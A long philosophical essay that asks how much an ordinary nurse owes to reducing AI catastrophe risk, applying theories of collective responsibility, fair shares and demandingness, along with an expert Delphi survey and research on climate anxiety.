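The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, thought that someone who buys a shirt shares responsibility for conditions in the factory that made it, even though the shopper never joined the factory. Young traced how one department store, J.C. Penney, bought clothes made in the Philippines through an American importer, who passed its specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many smaller factories, which sent work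 out to people's homes. Workers in this industry often work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and their wages are generally a small part of the retail price, often under 6%. Most of the firms in the chain compete fiercely on price, so none of them can easily improve conditions alone.

Young called this structural injustice, which exists when many people's ordinary actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce the injustice shares a responsibility to remedy it. Young didn't mean that shoppers are guilty. The responsibility in her model is mainly forward-looking, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

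Four considerations guide how much each person should do and where:

- **Power.** People should concentrate on the processes they can influence. The nurse has almost no influence over how companies train AI, but she may have some over how her hospital uses it.
- **Privilege.** People who benefit from the injustice have more responsibility, partly because they can usually change their behaviour without much hardship. The nurse saves a little time with her chatbot, while the founders of AI companies have become extremely rich.
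- **Interest.** Victims have the greatest interest in ending an injustice, so they share the responsibility too. Garment workers, for example, should help organise their own factories.
- **Collective ability.** People who already belong to a union, church or other organisation can act together more easily. If the nurse belongs to a union, she could propose a motion about AI at its next meeting.

The guides are a sensible place for the nurse to start, especially the last one. But interest is less helpful for AI than for sweatshops. Everyone is a possible victim of extinction, so she can't use it to decide whether she should do more than her neighbour.

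AI risk is also probably not a structural injustice, which Young distinguished from wrongs that particular people commit. Sweatshops survive because of millions of purchases and thousands of contracts, but a few companies decide whether to train the most powerful AI models. If a handful of executives are recklessly endangering everyone, the natural response is to hold them liable instead of spreading the responsibility over everybody who has used a chatbot.

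Critics have focused most on what counts as a connection. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) finds the model intuitively appealing but sets out to clarify that term. Without a limit, the nurse is connected to the people who sewed her uniform, mined the cobalt in her phone and trained her chatbot, and she can't campaign for all of them in three hours a week. Martha Nussbaum also argued, in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that Young couldn't keep blame out of her model for long, because if a person has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing, others can blame her for it next year. Nussbaum seems right, so the nurse needs to know what would count as doing enough.

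### Obligations that people share

Kutz and Young both begin with a harm and ask who is involved in it. Björnsson begins instead with what people could achieve together. In *On individual and shared obligations*, he defends what he calls the "activist's perspective". Activists think that *we* can largely solve a problem with acceptable sacrifices, that we are therefore obligated to solve it, and that the same facts give each of us some obligation to help, at least if the chance of success is high enough.

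It seems odd to say that the people who worry about AI have an obligation as a group, because they can't decide anything together. Unlike a government, they have no common meeting where they could adopt a plan.

Björnsson answers with an example about teenagers who have chased a cat up a tree. Putting up the ladder takes at least two people, so if only one teenager is willing, she has no obligation to rescue the cat, because she can't. But the teenagers together are obliged to rescue it, since they would have done so if all of them had cared about the cat as much as they should. In general, Björnsson thinks people share an obligation to do something when it is morally important and would be sure to happen if they all cared as morality requires. They don't always need to organise, since teenagers who care about a sleeping neighbour can keep the street quiet if each lowers their own voice.

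It is less clear what would happen if everyone cared properly about AI. Some people would campaign for a treaty, others would oppose it because they thought a reckless country would break it, and others would conclude that the danger was imaginary. Climate activists disagree too, but nearly all of them want lower emissions. If people cared properly about AI, they might agree only to learn something about the danger and insist on outside supervision of the companies. Their shared obligation would then be to do those two things, which is less than many campaigners want but more than people have done.

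It is less clear what this requires of the nurse, and one of Björnsson's own examples suggests that writing futile letters would be a mistake. Two people are struggling to save a man from drowning. An off-duty lifeguard's help would almost certainly save the man, but the lifeguard is hesitating on the shore and can't be persuaded. A weak swimmer could join the rescue without improving the man's chances, or he could help a second man who has almost reached the shore by himself. Björnsson thinks that even the slightest help to the second man outweighs any reason to join the rescue for the sake of joining. Similarly, if the nurse's letters would change nothing, she should apparently spend the evening sitting with a lonely patient instead.

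To show that individuals have climate duties, Björnsson therefore relies on their small effects on risk. He imagines a town where 200 people have a gene that gives them a 50% chance of developing a deadly lung cancer. Exposing the town to a carcinogen would raise the chance to 52% and the expected number of deaths from 100 to 104. Nobody could tell which deaths the exposure had caused, but exposing the town would clearly be wrong. The example convincingly shows that people can have duties about risks even when they harm nobody in particular. But it can't support a duty for the nurse if the nurse's effect on the risk is exactly zero.

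One part of the account still holds. Björnsson points out that a person can help by making a solution fairer, cheaper or faster, as well as more likely. If enough people are going to campaign for an AI law anyway, the nurse could take over a few hours of telephone calls from an exhausted volunteer. This wouldn't affect whether the law passed, but it would spread the work more fairly.

Stephanie Collins took a stricter view in "Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties" (2013). She argued that an unorganised crowd cannot have duties, because it has no way of making decisions. But its members can have duties to turn it into a group that can make decisions, which she called "collectivization duties". Suppose that a swimmer is drowning and the strangers on the beach could save her only by launching a heavy boat together. They are not yet a crew that could have a duty to rescue her, but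 each of them can have a duty to shout for help, see who else is willing and take hold of the boat.

Anne Schwenkenbecher is more willing to say that people who haven't organised have duties. In "Joint Moral Duties" (2014), she argued that strangers can hold a duty jointly if they can act together. In later work she described how a person might discover such a duty by first asking what "we" should do and then working out their own part. Collins and Schwenkenbecher disagree about who has the duty before the crew forms, but a person on the beach would do much the same on either view.

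The duty is easier to meet for the nurse than for the people on the beach, because organisations that campaign on AI already exist. She could tell one of them, or her union branch, that she will come to a meeting if enough others do. She would have to do almost nothing until the others turn up. A stranger who takes hold of the boat has done what he owed even if nobody joins him and the swimmer drowns, so the duty doesn't depend on success.

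But the no-difference argument also applies to the earlier step of joining a group. A boat that needs six rowers can't leave with five, whereas an organisation with 100,000 members can do nothing new with one more. Collins and Schwenkenbecher are therefore much more persuasive about small groups. The nurse may owe more to a union branch where she would be the third person to raise the subject than to a national campaign where her joining would hardly matter. If she tries and nobody responds, she doesn't have to keep trying.

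### "What if everyone did that?"

A walker who cuts across a newly sown lawn does no visible damage, but if everyone did the same, there would be no lawn. Marcus Singer argued in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that if it would be bad for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. If everyone ignored the risks of AI, no voter would press a government to supervise the companies, so by this principle the nurse shouldn't ignore them.

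As it stands, the test forbids too much. If everyone became a nurse, nobody would grow any food, but a nurse has done nothing wrong by becoming one. Singer's answer was to set aside cases where it would be bad if everyone did a thing and also bad if nobody did. Campaigning about AI for three hours a week is such a case, because if everyone did it, nobody would have time to coach children or run a blood drive. The test can support at most a small duty, such as learning the basic facts and considering AI when voting, that everyone could fulfil without neglecting other things.

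Even this depends on how we describe what the nurse is doing. "Ignoring AI" sounds bad if everyone does it, but "looking after patients and leaving AI to other people when enough of them are working on it" sounds fine, because nobody would then leave the work when too few were doing it. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that once the description includes everything relevant about how others behave, the test gives the same answer as asking what the single act will do. If he is right, the test does not avoid the no-difference argument.

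In Immanuel Kant's version, the test is whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. Suppose the nurse hopes that campaigners will succeed and expects to enjoy the safety they win, but stays at home because she would rather watch television. She can't want everyone to act on that principle, because she is counting on some people to campaign. Leist (2014), in *Why Participate in Pro-Environmental Action?*, makes a related suggestion about the environment, that individual responsibility comes from implicitly taking advantage of collective action.

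This objection to free-riding doesn't depend on whether her letter would work, but it doesn't apply to everyone who stays at home. A sceptic who thinks the campaign is pointless isn't counting on it, and a volunteer firefighter could reasonably say that campaigners rely on her as much as she relies on them. Kant also thought the duty to help others leaves people much freedom about whom to help and when. He would object more to the nurse exempting herself from all common work than to her choosing a cause other than AI.

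### Integrity and character

Marion Hourdequin applied the idea of integrity to climate change in "Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations" (2010). She was responding to philosophers who thought individuals should work for better laws but had no duty to cut their own emissions first. In her view, someone who campaigns for climate laws while living as if emissions didn't matter has personal commitments that are inconsistent with her political ones. Hourdequin also drew on Confucian philosophy to argue that people shape one another's behaviour, but this argument depends on effects, so it can't establish a duty for the nurse if the nurse's actions have none.

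If the nurse tells her friends that AI may kill them all but never spends any time on the risk, something is clearly wrong. Either she doesn't believe what she says or she isn't acting on it. Writing an occasional letter and paying some attention to the subject at elections would be enough to fix this, since integrity doesn't require anyone to organise her life around her greatest fear.

Someone who worries about AI but does nothing could restore her integrity just as well by ceasing to care. A colleague who has never thought about AI has no gap between belief and action, so he has no duty of integrity to act. It would be strange if worrying about a danger gave her a duty that he avoids by being indifferent. Integrity better explains what people owe once they have a commitment than why they should have one.

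We can criticise the indifferent colleague by appealing to virtue too. In "Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments" (1983), Thomas Hill described a wealthy man who cut down the trees in his yard and covered it with asphalt. Hill thought that even if the man violated nobody's rights, we could still ask what sort of person would do that. We could ask the same about a person who learns that many AI researchers see a serious chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and then changes the subject. He may be callous or lazy, or he may be tired after working three night shifts.

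In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reply to arguments of this sort. They again deny that morality requires anyone to give up "joyguzzling", their name for pleasure drives like the one in Sinnott-Armstrong's 2005 example. But in a passage that Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018) quotes, they say it "may well be optimal or virtuous to refrain". Even if every fully virtuous person would stay at home, that would show only that staying at home is ideal. Giving to a particular charity is generous, for example, but a person who doesn't give to it has usually done nothing wrong. Some virtues, such as honesty, do create requirements, but then a critic has to show that the driver lied to someone, harmed someone or broke some other moral rule.

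The reply works well against the claim that virtue requires the nurse to write one particular letter, but less well against the claim that it requires her to do something at some point. A man who never gave any time or money to anything outside his own household would be worse than merely imperfect, even though no single refusal was wrong. So virtue may well require some public spirit, but it probably doesn't require the nurse to direct hers at AI.

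Skjerve and Lavik disagree with Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong about joyguzzling, but they don't want to rely on virtue either. They point out that we should want people to pollute less in order to reduce the harm from global warming, which has little to do with the driver's character. The same goes for AI. A nurse who writes to Congress mainly to think well of herself cares more about her own goodness than about the danger.

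### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The crewmen dropped bombs, the shoppers bought shirts, and drivers burn petrol. In each case people add something to the harm, or at least to the process that produces it. The philosopher Corey Katz relies on this in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, published on the Blog of the APA. Peter Unger's book *Living High and Letting Die* condemned rich people for not giving more to the poor. Katz thinks people who produce emissions for the sake of luxuries may be doing something even worse, which he calls "Living High and Risking Killing".

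Katz still doubts that any single driver wrongs anyone, and he thinks a driver's main duty is to work for better laws. John Broome took a stricter view in *Climate Matters* (2012). He argued that justice requires each of us to emit no greenhouse gas, because our emissions harm other people for our own benefit, and that we can satisfy this duty by paying to offset what we emit. He estimated that an affluent person's lifetime emissions destroy about six months of healthy human life.

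The nurse may have nothing to offset, because the same companies would be training the same models if she had never been born. In *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, Placani bases the duty to cut emissions on membership of the group of emitters who together cause the harm. A bystander to AI development belongs to no such group. Even contributors may owe less than Placani's account suggests. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities to its victims.

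So the nurse's duty, if she has one, is to help prevent harm that other people may cause. Many moral views treat this kind of duty as weaker than the duty not to cause harm oneself. Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die" (1984) gives a well-known pair of cases that illustrate the difference. In the first, you are hurrying to save five people from drowning when you hear that one other person is in danger somewhere else, and you may leave him to save the five. In the second, a man is trapped on the only road to the five, and you can reach them only by driving over him. If you go on, five people live and one dies in both cases, yet most of us think that killing the man on the road would be wrong.

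James Rachels challenged the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975). Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. The example shows that failing to prevent a death can be as bad as causing one when a person wants the death and could easily prevent it. It doesn't follow that people must give up as much to prevent harm as to avoid causing it. A nurse who unplugs a patient's ventilator to charge her phone does something far worse than a nurse who doesn't pay for a ventilator at another hospital.

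Futility also affects duties not to harm and duties to prevent harm differently. A crewman who refuses to fly has kept out of the raid even if it goes ahead without him, so he can still fulfil a duty not to harm. But if the nurse's efforts have no chance of working, a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe gives her nothing to do. The no-difference argument therefore threatens her duty more than a driver's, so it matters that her chance of success, though tiny, probably isn't zero.

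Kutz's account doesn't extend from emitters to bystanders, since a bystander isn't taking part in anything. Young's applies only to the extent that a bystander's chatbot use and retirement fund connect her to the industry, which is a weak basis for a duty to spend evenings campaigning. Arguments from integrity and virtue still apply, because they never depended on causing harm, but they mostly recommend action without requiring it.

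Björnsson, Collins and Schwenkenbecher do better because they start from what people could do together. A stranger on the beach has to help with the boat even though he didn't push the swimmer in. The Kantian objection to free-riding also still applies, because a person can take unfair advantage of rescuers without having caused the emergency. Together, these arguments support a modest duty. The nurse should be willing to join others in dealing with a common danger, should say so where she might help a group to form, and shouldn't leave all such work to other people merely because it is convenient. This duty is weaker than a duty not to harm people, so her patients, her family or another good cause can more easily outweigh it. But most people who distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it still accept that we must help when doing so requires very little sacrifice.

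The table applies each account to the nurse and two other people. It assumes that none of them can change the outcome alone and that AI companies are wrongly endangering the public. The employee helps build the models.

| Account | The nurse | Someone who pays for AI tools daily | An employee of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicity (Kutz) | No duty | Probably no duty, since a customer needn't share the company's aims | Accountable for the company's wrongs |
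| Social connection (Young) | A slight responsibility, best met through a union or similar group | A somewhat larger one, because she benefits more and supports the industry | A large one, because she has more power and privilege |
| Shared obligation (Björnsson) | Shares an obligation, but needn't do anything futile | The same | The same, with more useful ways to help |
| Helping a group become able to act (Collins, Schwenkenbecher) | Be ready to join, and speak up in small groups | The same, perhaps with other customers | Try to organise colleagues |
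| "What if everyone did that?" | Don't leave all common work to others | The same | The same, and don't rely on "someone else would take my job" |
| Integrity (Hourdequin) | Act on the worries she professes | Reconsider paying if she calls the companies reckless | Press for change or leave if she thinks the company reckless |
| Virtue, after Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's reply | Helping with AI is admirable but not required | Cutting back is admirable but not required | Leaving is required only if the work harms people or breaks another moral rule |

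## How responsibility is divided and how much one person must do

People who share a duty to help with a common danger still have to divide the work. An equal split would require as much from a nurse as from the head of OpenAI. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) look for a better division by applying five principles from the climate change debate to AI.

The philosopher Erik Persson and the political scientist Maria Hedlund, both at Lund University, consider only forward-looking responsibility and put individuals, companies and governments into a single scheme. They doubt that a company can be responsible in any deep sense, because it isn't conscious, but they think it is practical to treat it as if it could be, as the law does.

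### Five principles

*Effectiveness* means giving responsibility to those who will achieve the most with it. For AI, these are mainly large companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich countries. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether excluding ordinary people altogether would be even more effective. But they warn that even an efficient division will fail if those who must carry it out find it grossly unfair.

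*Equality* could mean that everyone has the same responsibility, which is impossible while people differ so much in knowledge, power and money. It could also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way will spread AI's risks and benefits most evenly. Persson and Hedlund argue that involving more kinds of people would help, because they would bring more perspectives. This is plausible for a hospital, where nurses know things about alarms that programmers don't, but less plausible for extinction, which would kill every group alike.

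*Desert* usually means that those who caused a problem should fix it. Most of the harm people fear from AI hasn't happened yet, so Persson and Hedlund look instead at who is creating the risks and the possible benefits. This gives more responsibility to companies, governments and people who work with AI. A drawback is that responsibility tends to bring influence, and these groups already have the most.

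*Need* is normally a reason to ask less of someone. Many climate philosophers think poor countries should pay little or nothing towards cutting emissions. But for AI, Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to its effects, and they argue that vulnerable people should have more responsibility, because if they had less, others could use this as an excuse to ignore them. This places a greater burden on the people most at risk, so it makes sense only if responsibility really does bring power.

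*Ability* limits all the other principles, because "ought" implies "can". But abilities can grow, and if there are good reasons for someone to take on more responsibility, Persson and Hedlund think that she may have a duty to become more able and that the rest of us may have a duty to help her. They also suggest that "can" implies "ought" to some degree when everyone agrees that a task needs doing, as long as the burden on the person isn't too great.

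| Principle | Most individuals | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Little, and perhaps none | A great deal | A great deal, if they are rich and powerful |
| Equality | As much as their knowledge, power and money allow | Less dominance over decisions | Should make it easier for people to take part |
| Desert | Little, unless they work with AI | A great deal, because they create the risks | A great deal |
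| Need | Some, and more if they are vulnerable | Should use their abilities to help the vulnerable | The same, and should give the vulnerable a say |
| Ability | What they can do now, plus some learning | A great deal | A great deal, including helping others become able |

Companies and governments have a lot to do under all five principles. The principles differ mainly in how much responsibility people like the nurse have, which is very little under effectiveness and rather more under need.

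### Responsibility without influence

Persson and Hedlund claim that anyone who gives a person responsibility must also give her enough influence to carry it out. They say it would be both immoral and irrational for an organisation's annual meeting to make the board responsible for finances but forbid it to make any decisions about money.

Campaigners tell the nurse that AI is everyone's problem, but she has no say in what Anthropic trains next. By Persson and Hedlund's standard, she therefore can't be responsible for what the company builds, though she can be responsible for things she controls, such as writing a letter or voting. Telling her to care about AI is fair if it means asking her to do these small things, but not if it means that a catastrophe would be partly her fault.

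Persson and Hedlund's claim is less convincing as a way of giving people power. In 1971 Keep America Beautiful, a group whose backers included makers of drinks and packaging, ran a television advertisement telling Americans that people start pollution and people can stop it. The advertisement made viewers responsible for litter but gave them no say over whether drinks came in throwaway bottles. Persson and Hedlund could rightly reply that this is exactly what they condemn. But it also means that calling someone responsible gives her only an argument for having influence, which has no effect unless somebody with power accepts it.

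A nurse in Nairobi has even less say than the nurse in Ohio. An AI catastrophe could kill her too, but she can't vote in the United States, where many of the leading companies have their headquarters. It would be wrong to tell her that the direction of AI is her responsibility and leave it at that, or to excuse her and then decide everything without her. People can have a right to a say without a duty to do the work, and Persson and Hedlund's argument supports the Nairobi nurse's right better than it supports her having the duty.

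### What the experts think

Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people with influence over AI at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The experts disagreed about how to divide responsibility, but influence came up as an important basis for it. Several also thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require.

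People with influence hold this view even though it gives them more to do, which counts slightly in its favour. But it also suits them, because if only influential people are responsible, they can keep making the decisions. Interviews with nurses might have produced a different emphasis.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger study, asked experts to rate responsibility numerically. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

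The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, with each person rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies carried on as usual.

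The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable precautions, both fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10% even then, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The nurse shouldn't add these percentages together and conclude that disaster is almost certain, because several of the catastrophes might well happen together, and the researchers didn't ask how likely at least one was. Only 20% of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or through colleagues took part. Others volunteered, and volunteers may be unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The numbers are good evidence that many specialists are alarmed, but they don't reliably measure exactly how much danger there is.

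The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each group was to each risk and how responsible it was for dealing with that risk. They gave users and the wider public a median of 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. For responsibility, they usually gave the public 2 or 3, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5. One expert wrote that the public "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

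This split is common in other industries. Airline passengers can die in a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Passengers can usually leave that work to others because compulsory standards, inspections and legal liability deter airlines from neglecting safety. The Delphi study describes such arrangements for AI as new or missing. If so, the public can't yet rely on others in the same way, because somebody first has to press for the rules.

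Experts can help to show who is *able* to reduce a risk. A kidney specialist can tell a family that a transplant would save a patient, and a specialist in AI can tell the nurse that changing a model before its release will protect more people than warning them afterwards. But the doctor can't work out from medical training whether the patient's brother has to donate a kidney, and nobody can work out from knowledge of AI what the nurse owes.

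One reason the study's ratings can't settle this question is that they combine three things: whether a group should act, whether it can, and how much it contributes to the harm. A low rating for the public might mean that ordinary people can't do much, or that it would be unfair to ask them. The study calls disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that it is mostly about values and more data wouldn't resolve it. It describes users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high for many risks in another, so the nurse can't learn much from it about her responsibility when she uses a chatbot. She also can't tell from a rating of 2 out of 5 whether she owes two hours a year or two hundred.

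### Five hours or five hundred

Suppose, using invented figures, that making AI safe required a billion hours of public effort every year and that 200 million American adults could help. If all of them helped, each would have to give five hours a year. If only 1% helped, each of those two million people would have to give 500. The nurse has 156 free hours a year, so she could easily give five, but to give 500 she would have to cut her paid work by more than eight full weeks.

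Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the best-known argument for doing far more than five hours. At the time, about nine million refugees from East Bengal were at risk of starvation. Keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and argued that he ought to wade in because muddy clothes matter much less than a child's death.

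From this case he drew the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent something very bad only when we needn't sacrifice anything morally significant. Even on the weaker principle, he thought people had to give away the money they would otherwise spend on clothes just to look well dressed. He considered this a duty, not an act of charity that people may praise but needn't practise.

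Singer considered an argument just like the one for stopping at five hours. On this argument, he had no obligation to give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replied that the premise is hypothetical and that most people wouldn't in fact give. The refugees would still be hungry after his first £5, so another pound would help them. Similarly, the nurse can't defend stopping at five hours by pointing out that five would be enough if everyone else helped.

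If all the donors followed Singer's advice at once without knowing about one another, they would give more than the refugees could use. Singer answered that people can normally see what others are giving and stop when there is enough. In the invented case, he would ask the nurse for only five hours if she could expect everyone else to help too.

If only 1% help, his stronger principle could require all 156 of her free hours and perhaps some of her working hours. He concluded that, given the state of the world at the time, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, though he acknowledged that someone who wears herself out will be less effective.

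But Singer's principle is about what she can prevent. Wading into the pond will almost certainly save the child, while an hour spent on AI adds at most a tiny chance of success. If two million people each gave 156 hours, the total would be 312 million, less than a third of the billion. If that much work brings some of the benefit, her hours help. If anything less than a billion hours achieves nothing, her hours are wasted, and Singer's principle would require her to spend them on something else, such as volunteering at a hospice.

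Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thought that views like Singer's were unfair to people who do their part, because they require more of them when others refuse to help. He accepted that morality could require a lot of people, and he regarded complaints about excessive demands as little more than a defence of the status quo. He saw helping others as a shared project in which each person owes her fair share, which is what she would have to do if everyone who should help did so. The nurse would therefore owe five hours a year, or 25 minutes a month, whether 200 million people helped or two million.

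*fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that their suffering is much worse than ours would be. Suppose you and a stranger come to a pond where two children are drowning. Your fair share is to save one. If the stranger walks off after you have pulled out the first child, it would be monstrous to leave the second to drown.

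The objection shows that a fair share can't always be the limit. But saving the second child takes a minute and will almost certainly work, whereas doing other people's share of the work on AI would take the nurse hundreds of hours and might achieve nothing. She could accept that she must sometimes do more than her share without accepting that she must give all 156 hours.

Murphy's view also raises the question of whose failures to count. Treating the AI companies' behaviour as part of the problem, and dividing what remains among the people who could help, is more sensible than assuming the companies do everything they should. On that assumption, campaigners might have nothing to do, and the nurse's fair share would be zero. The same reasoning would have excused people from helping the refugees in 1971, many of whom were fleeing a civil war that other people had started.

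A fair share can also be large. If the work required 10 billion hours, the nurse's share would be 50 hours, but if it required 40 billion, her share would be 200 hours, which is more than all her free time.

Garrett Cullity looked for a different limit in *The Moral Demands of Affluence*. He contrasts two ways of reasoning from the case of a child drowning in a pond. On an *iterative* approach, we treat each person in need as though she were the first, while on an *aggregative* approach we also count what we have already given up.

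The difference becomes large when many people need help. Giving up five hours is a small sacrifice compared with even a slightly better chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the nurse agrees. Then someone asks her for another five, and the sacrifice is just as small. If she considers each request separately, she will agree 31 times and have one free hour left for the whole year, even though each request was reasonable. On the aggregative approach, she can refuse the tenth request because she has already given 45 hours.

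Cullity argued that an iterative approach leads to the extreme demand and that we should reject it. He reasoned that the interests we protect when we help people include friendship, music and projects of their own. A duty to help others have such lives would make little sense if it were wrong to live them ourselves. In *Requirement* (2004), the chapter on what follows in practice, Cullity says that his view is demanding but not puritanical. It condemns some personal spending, but not all of it.

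| View | If all 200 million help | If only 1% help |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's stronger principle | 5 hours | Up to 156, and perhaps more, unless her hours would do more good elsewhere |
| Murphy's fair share | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Cullity's limit on total sacrifice | 5 hours | More than 5, until the total she has given is too great |

The nurse has to judge when her total sacrifice has become too large, counting what she already gives to other causes, because Cullity doesn't set a number of hours. If she spends two hours a week driving an elderly neighbour to appointments, she will reach the limit sooner than a colleague who helps nobody.

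### Can the stakes swallow everything else?

The danger of extinction makes Singer's stronger principle harder to reject. Nothing the nurse could do with a free evening is as important as eight billion lives. If she had to weigh each concert or birthday dinner against human survival, she could never justify going.

Her evening won't decide whether humanity survives, so it is natural to weigh it against the difference her work would make, but that comparison doesn't always justify going to the concert. On the more hopeful of the invented figures for campaigning, each week's three hours save about one and a half lives on average, which a concert can hardly outweigh. On the gloomier figures, they save about one six-hundredth of a life. Whether she may go therefore seems to depend on figures that nobody knows.

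Cullity's argument is a better reply because it doesn't depend on those figures. Much of what would be lost in an extinction is ordinary life, such as going to concerts and eating dinner with friends. If such things were too trivial to justify an evening now, it would be hard to explain why we should save a world full of them. So saving humanity can't require everyone to stop living the kind of life that makes humanity worth saving. This doesn't prove that she may spend *every* evening on such things, since she could give some up and still have a good life.

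Susan Wolf similarly argued in "Moral Saints" (1982) that someone who spends every possible hour doing good has no time to read novels or learn an instrument, and she doubted that we should want people to live this way. Her argument would not persuade Singer, who saw no reason to treat the demands of his view as a criticism of it rather than of how most people live.

He has a point, because slave owners presumably found abolition very demanding. The objection that a duty demands too much is weak when comfortable people would lose only some comfort. It is much stronger when meeting the demand would damage other things that matter morally. In *Bleak House*, Dickens's Mrs Jellyby writes letters all day on behalf of a settlement in Africa while her own children go dirty and fall down the stairs. Even if every letter helped, she would be failing her children. The nurse has a duty to be alert for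 her patients and to give her family some of her attention, and she still has both duties even if a calculation about AI produces a large number.

### The harm of feeling responsible for everything

Very demanding moral views can also make people give up. In *Living with the extreme demand*, Eskelinen reports the worry that asking people to give away almost everything could make them indifferent to ethics in general. Singer discussed an older version from Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, who thought people might stop obeying moral rules altogether if the rules were too hard to follow.

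Singer replied that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others expect. Giving away half of one's income will seem absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous, but that could change. He also pointed out that the worry concerns only what we should demand from *other people*. A campaigner might have good reason to ask the nurse for just one letter, even if she owed more, because she would ignore a request for 156 hours. So the fact that nobody has asked the nurse for two letters doesn't show that she owes only one.

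Sound studies of people who feel personally responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe are hard to find. Research on "AI anxiety" often measures other worries. A 2019 scale by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, for example, includes questions about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and finding humanlike machines frightening. Someone who worries about her pay and has never thought about extinction could score high.

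The evidence about climate change is much better. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond. That fits Persson and Hedlund's argument, since these people cared about a problem while those with power over it did too little.

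Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied climate anxiety in 32 countries. In 31 of them, more anxious people had worse mental wellbeing. They were also more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways in 24 countries, but to take part in activism in only 12. These are correlations, so anxiety may not have caused the poor wellbeing or the action. Still, they give the nurse no reason to think she must be frightened to be useful.

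Feeling responsible for everything can be harmful in itself. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued in 1985 that an inflated sense of responsibility is central to obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with this disorder may believe they have decisive power to prevent a disaster, for example by checking the stove again. Most people who worry about AI do not have the disorder, but the nurse would make a similar mistake if she lay awake thinking the world's survival depended on her next letter.

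Guilt is also a poor guide to how much she owes, since conscientious people tend to feel it over small failings and careless people often don't feel it even over large ones. If she decides in advance what she will do this year and then does it, she has good reason not to worry about the rest. A person whose fear of AI stops her from sleeping or working should talk to a doctor, and may need to leave the subject alone until she is better.

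### Who has an excuse

Some people owe nothing at the moment. A warehouse worker with two jobs may have no free time, and a man having chemotherapy needs whatever energy he has left. A woman who cares day and night for her mother with dementia could write a letter only by leaving her mother alone or giving up sleep. Each of them would have to give up far more than an evening of television to help, with no greater chance of making a difference.

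The excuse depends on a person's circumstances, so it can end when they change. A new father might have no free time this year but a few free hours next year. An excuse can also be partial, since someone who can't give money or go to meetings might still be able to vote.

Poverty isn't always an excuse, and people with very little money often do a great deal for their neighbours. But they can fairly complain if someone with much more money and free time asks them to give as much. Persson and Hedlund's warning also applies here: excusing poor people from the work mustn't become a reason to leave them out of the decisions. A city that held hearings on AI only on weekday mornings would exclude many of the people whose jobs were most at risk.

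Excuses raise the fair share slightly. If 40 million of the 200 million adults had a good excuse, the other 160 million would each have to give six and a quarter hours instead of five to reach a billion. Murphy could accept this increase because the excused people have no part to do, so they aren't failing to do it, and the work is still divided fairly among those who can help.

The nurse has a demanding job and a household of four, so she may have weeks when she can do nothing about AI risk. This doesn't excuse her in general, because she has three free hours in an ordinary week. If her hospital asked her to work extra shifts during an epidemic, she could stop working on AI risk completely until the epidemic was over.

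### Who owes more

Some people have a larger share of the responsibility, whether it is divided by ability, desert or effectiveness. A security researcher who can find a dangerous flaw in an AI system before criminals do can contribute far more than another letter writer, and an hour of her time may achieve more than a year of the nurse's. A retired congressional aide might be able to reach a committee chair by phone. Such people shouldn't assume that five hours is enough.

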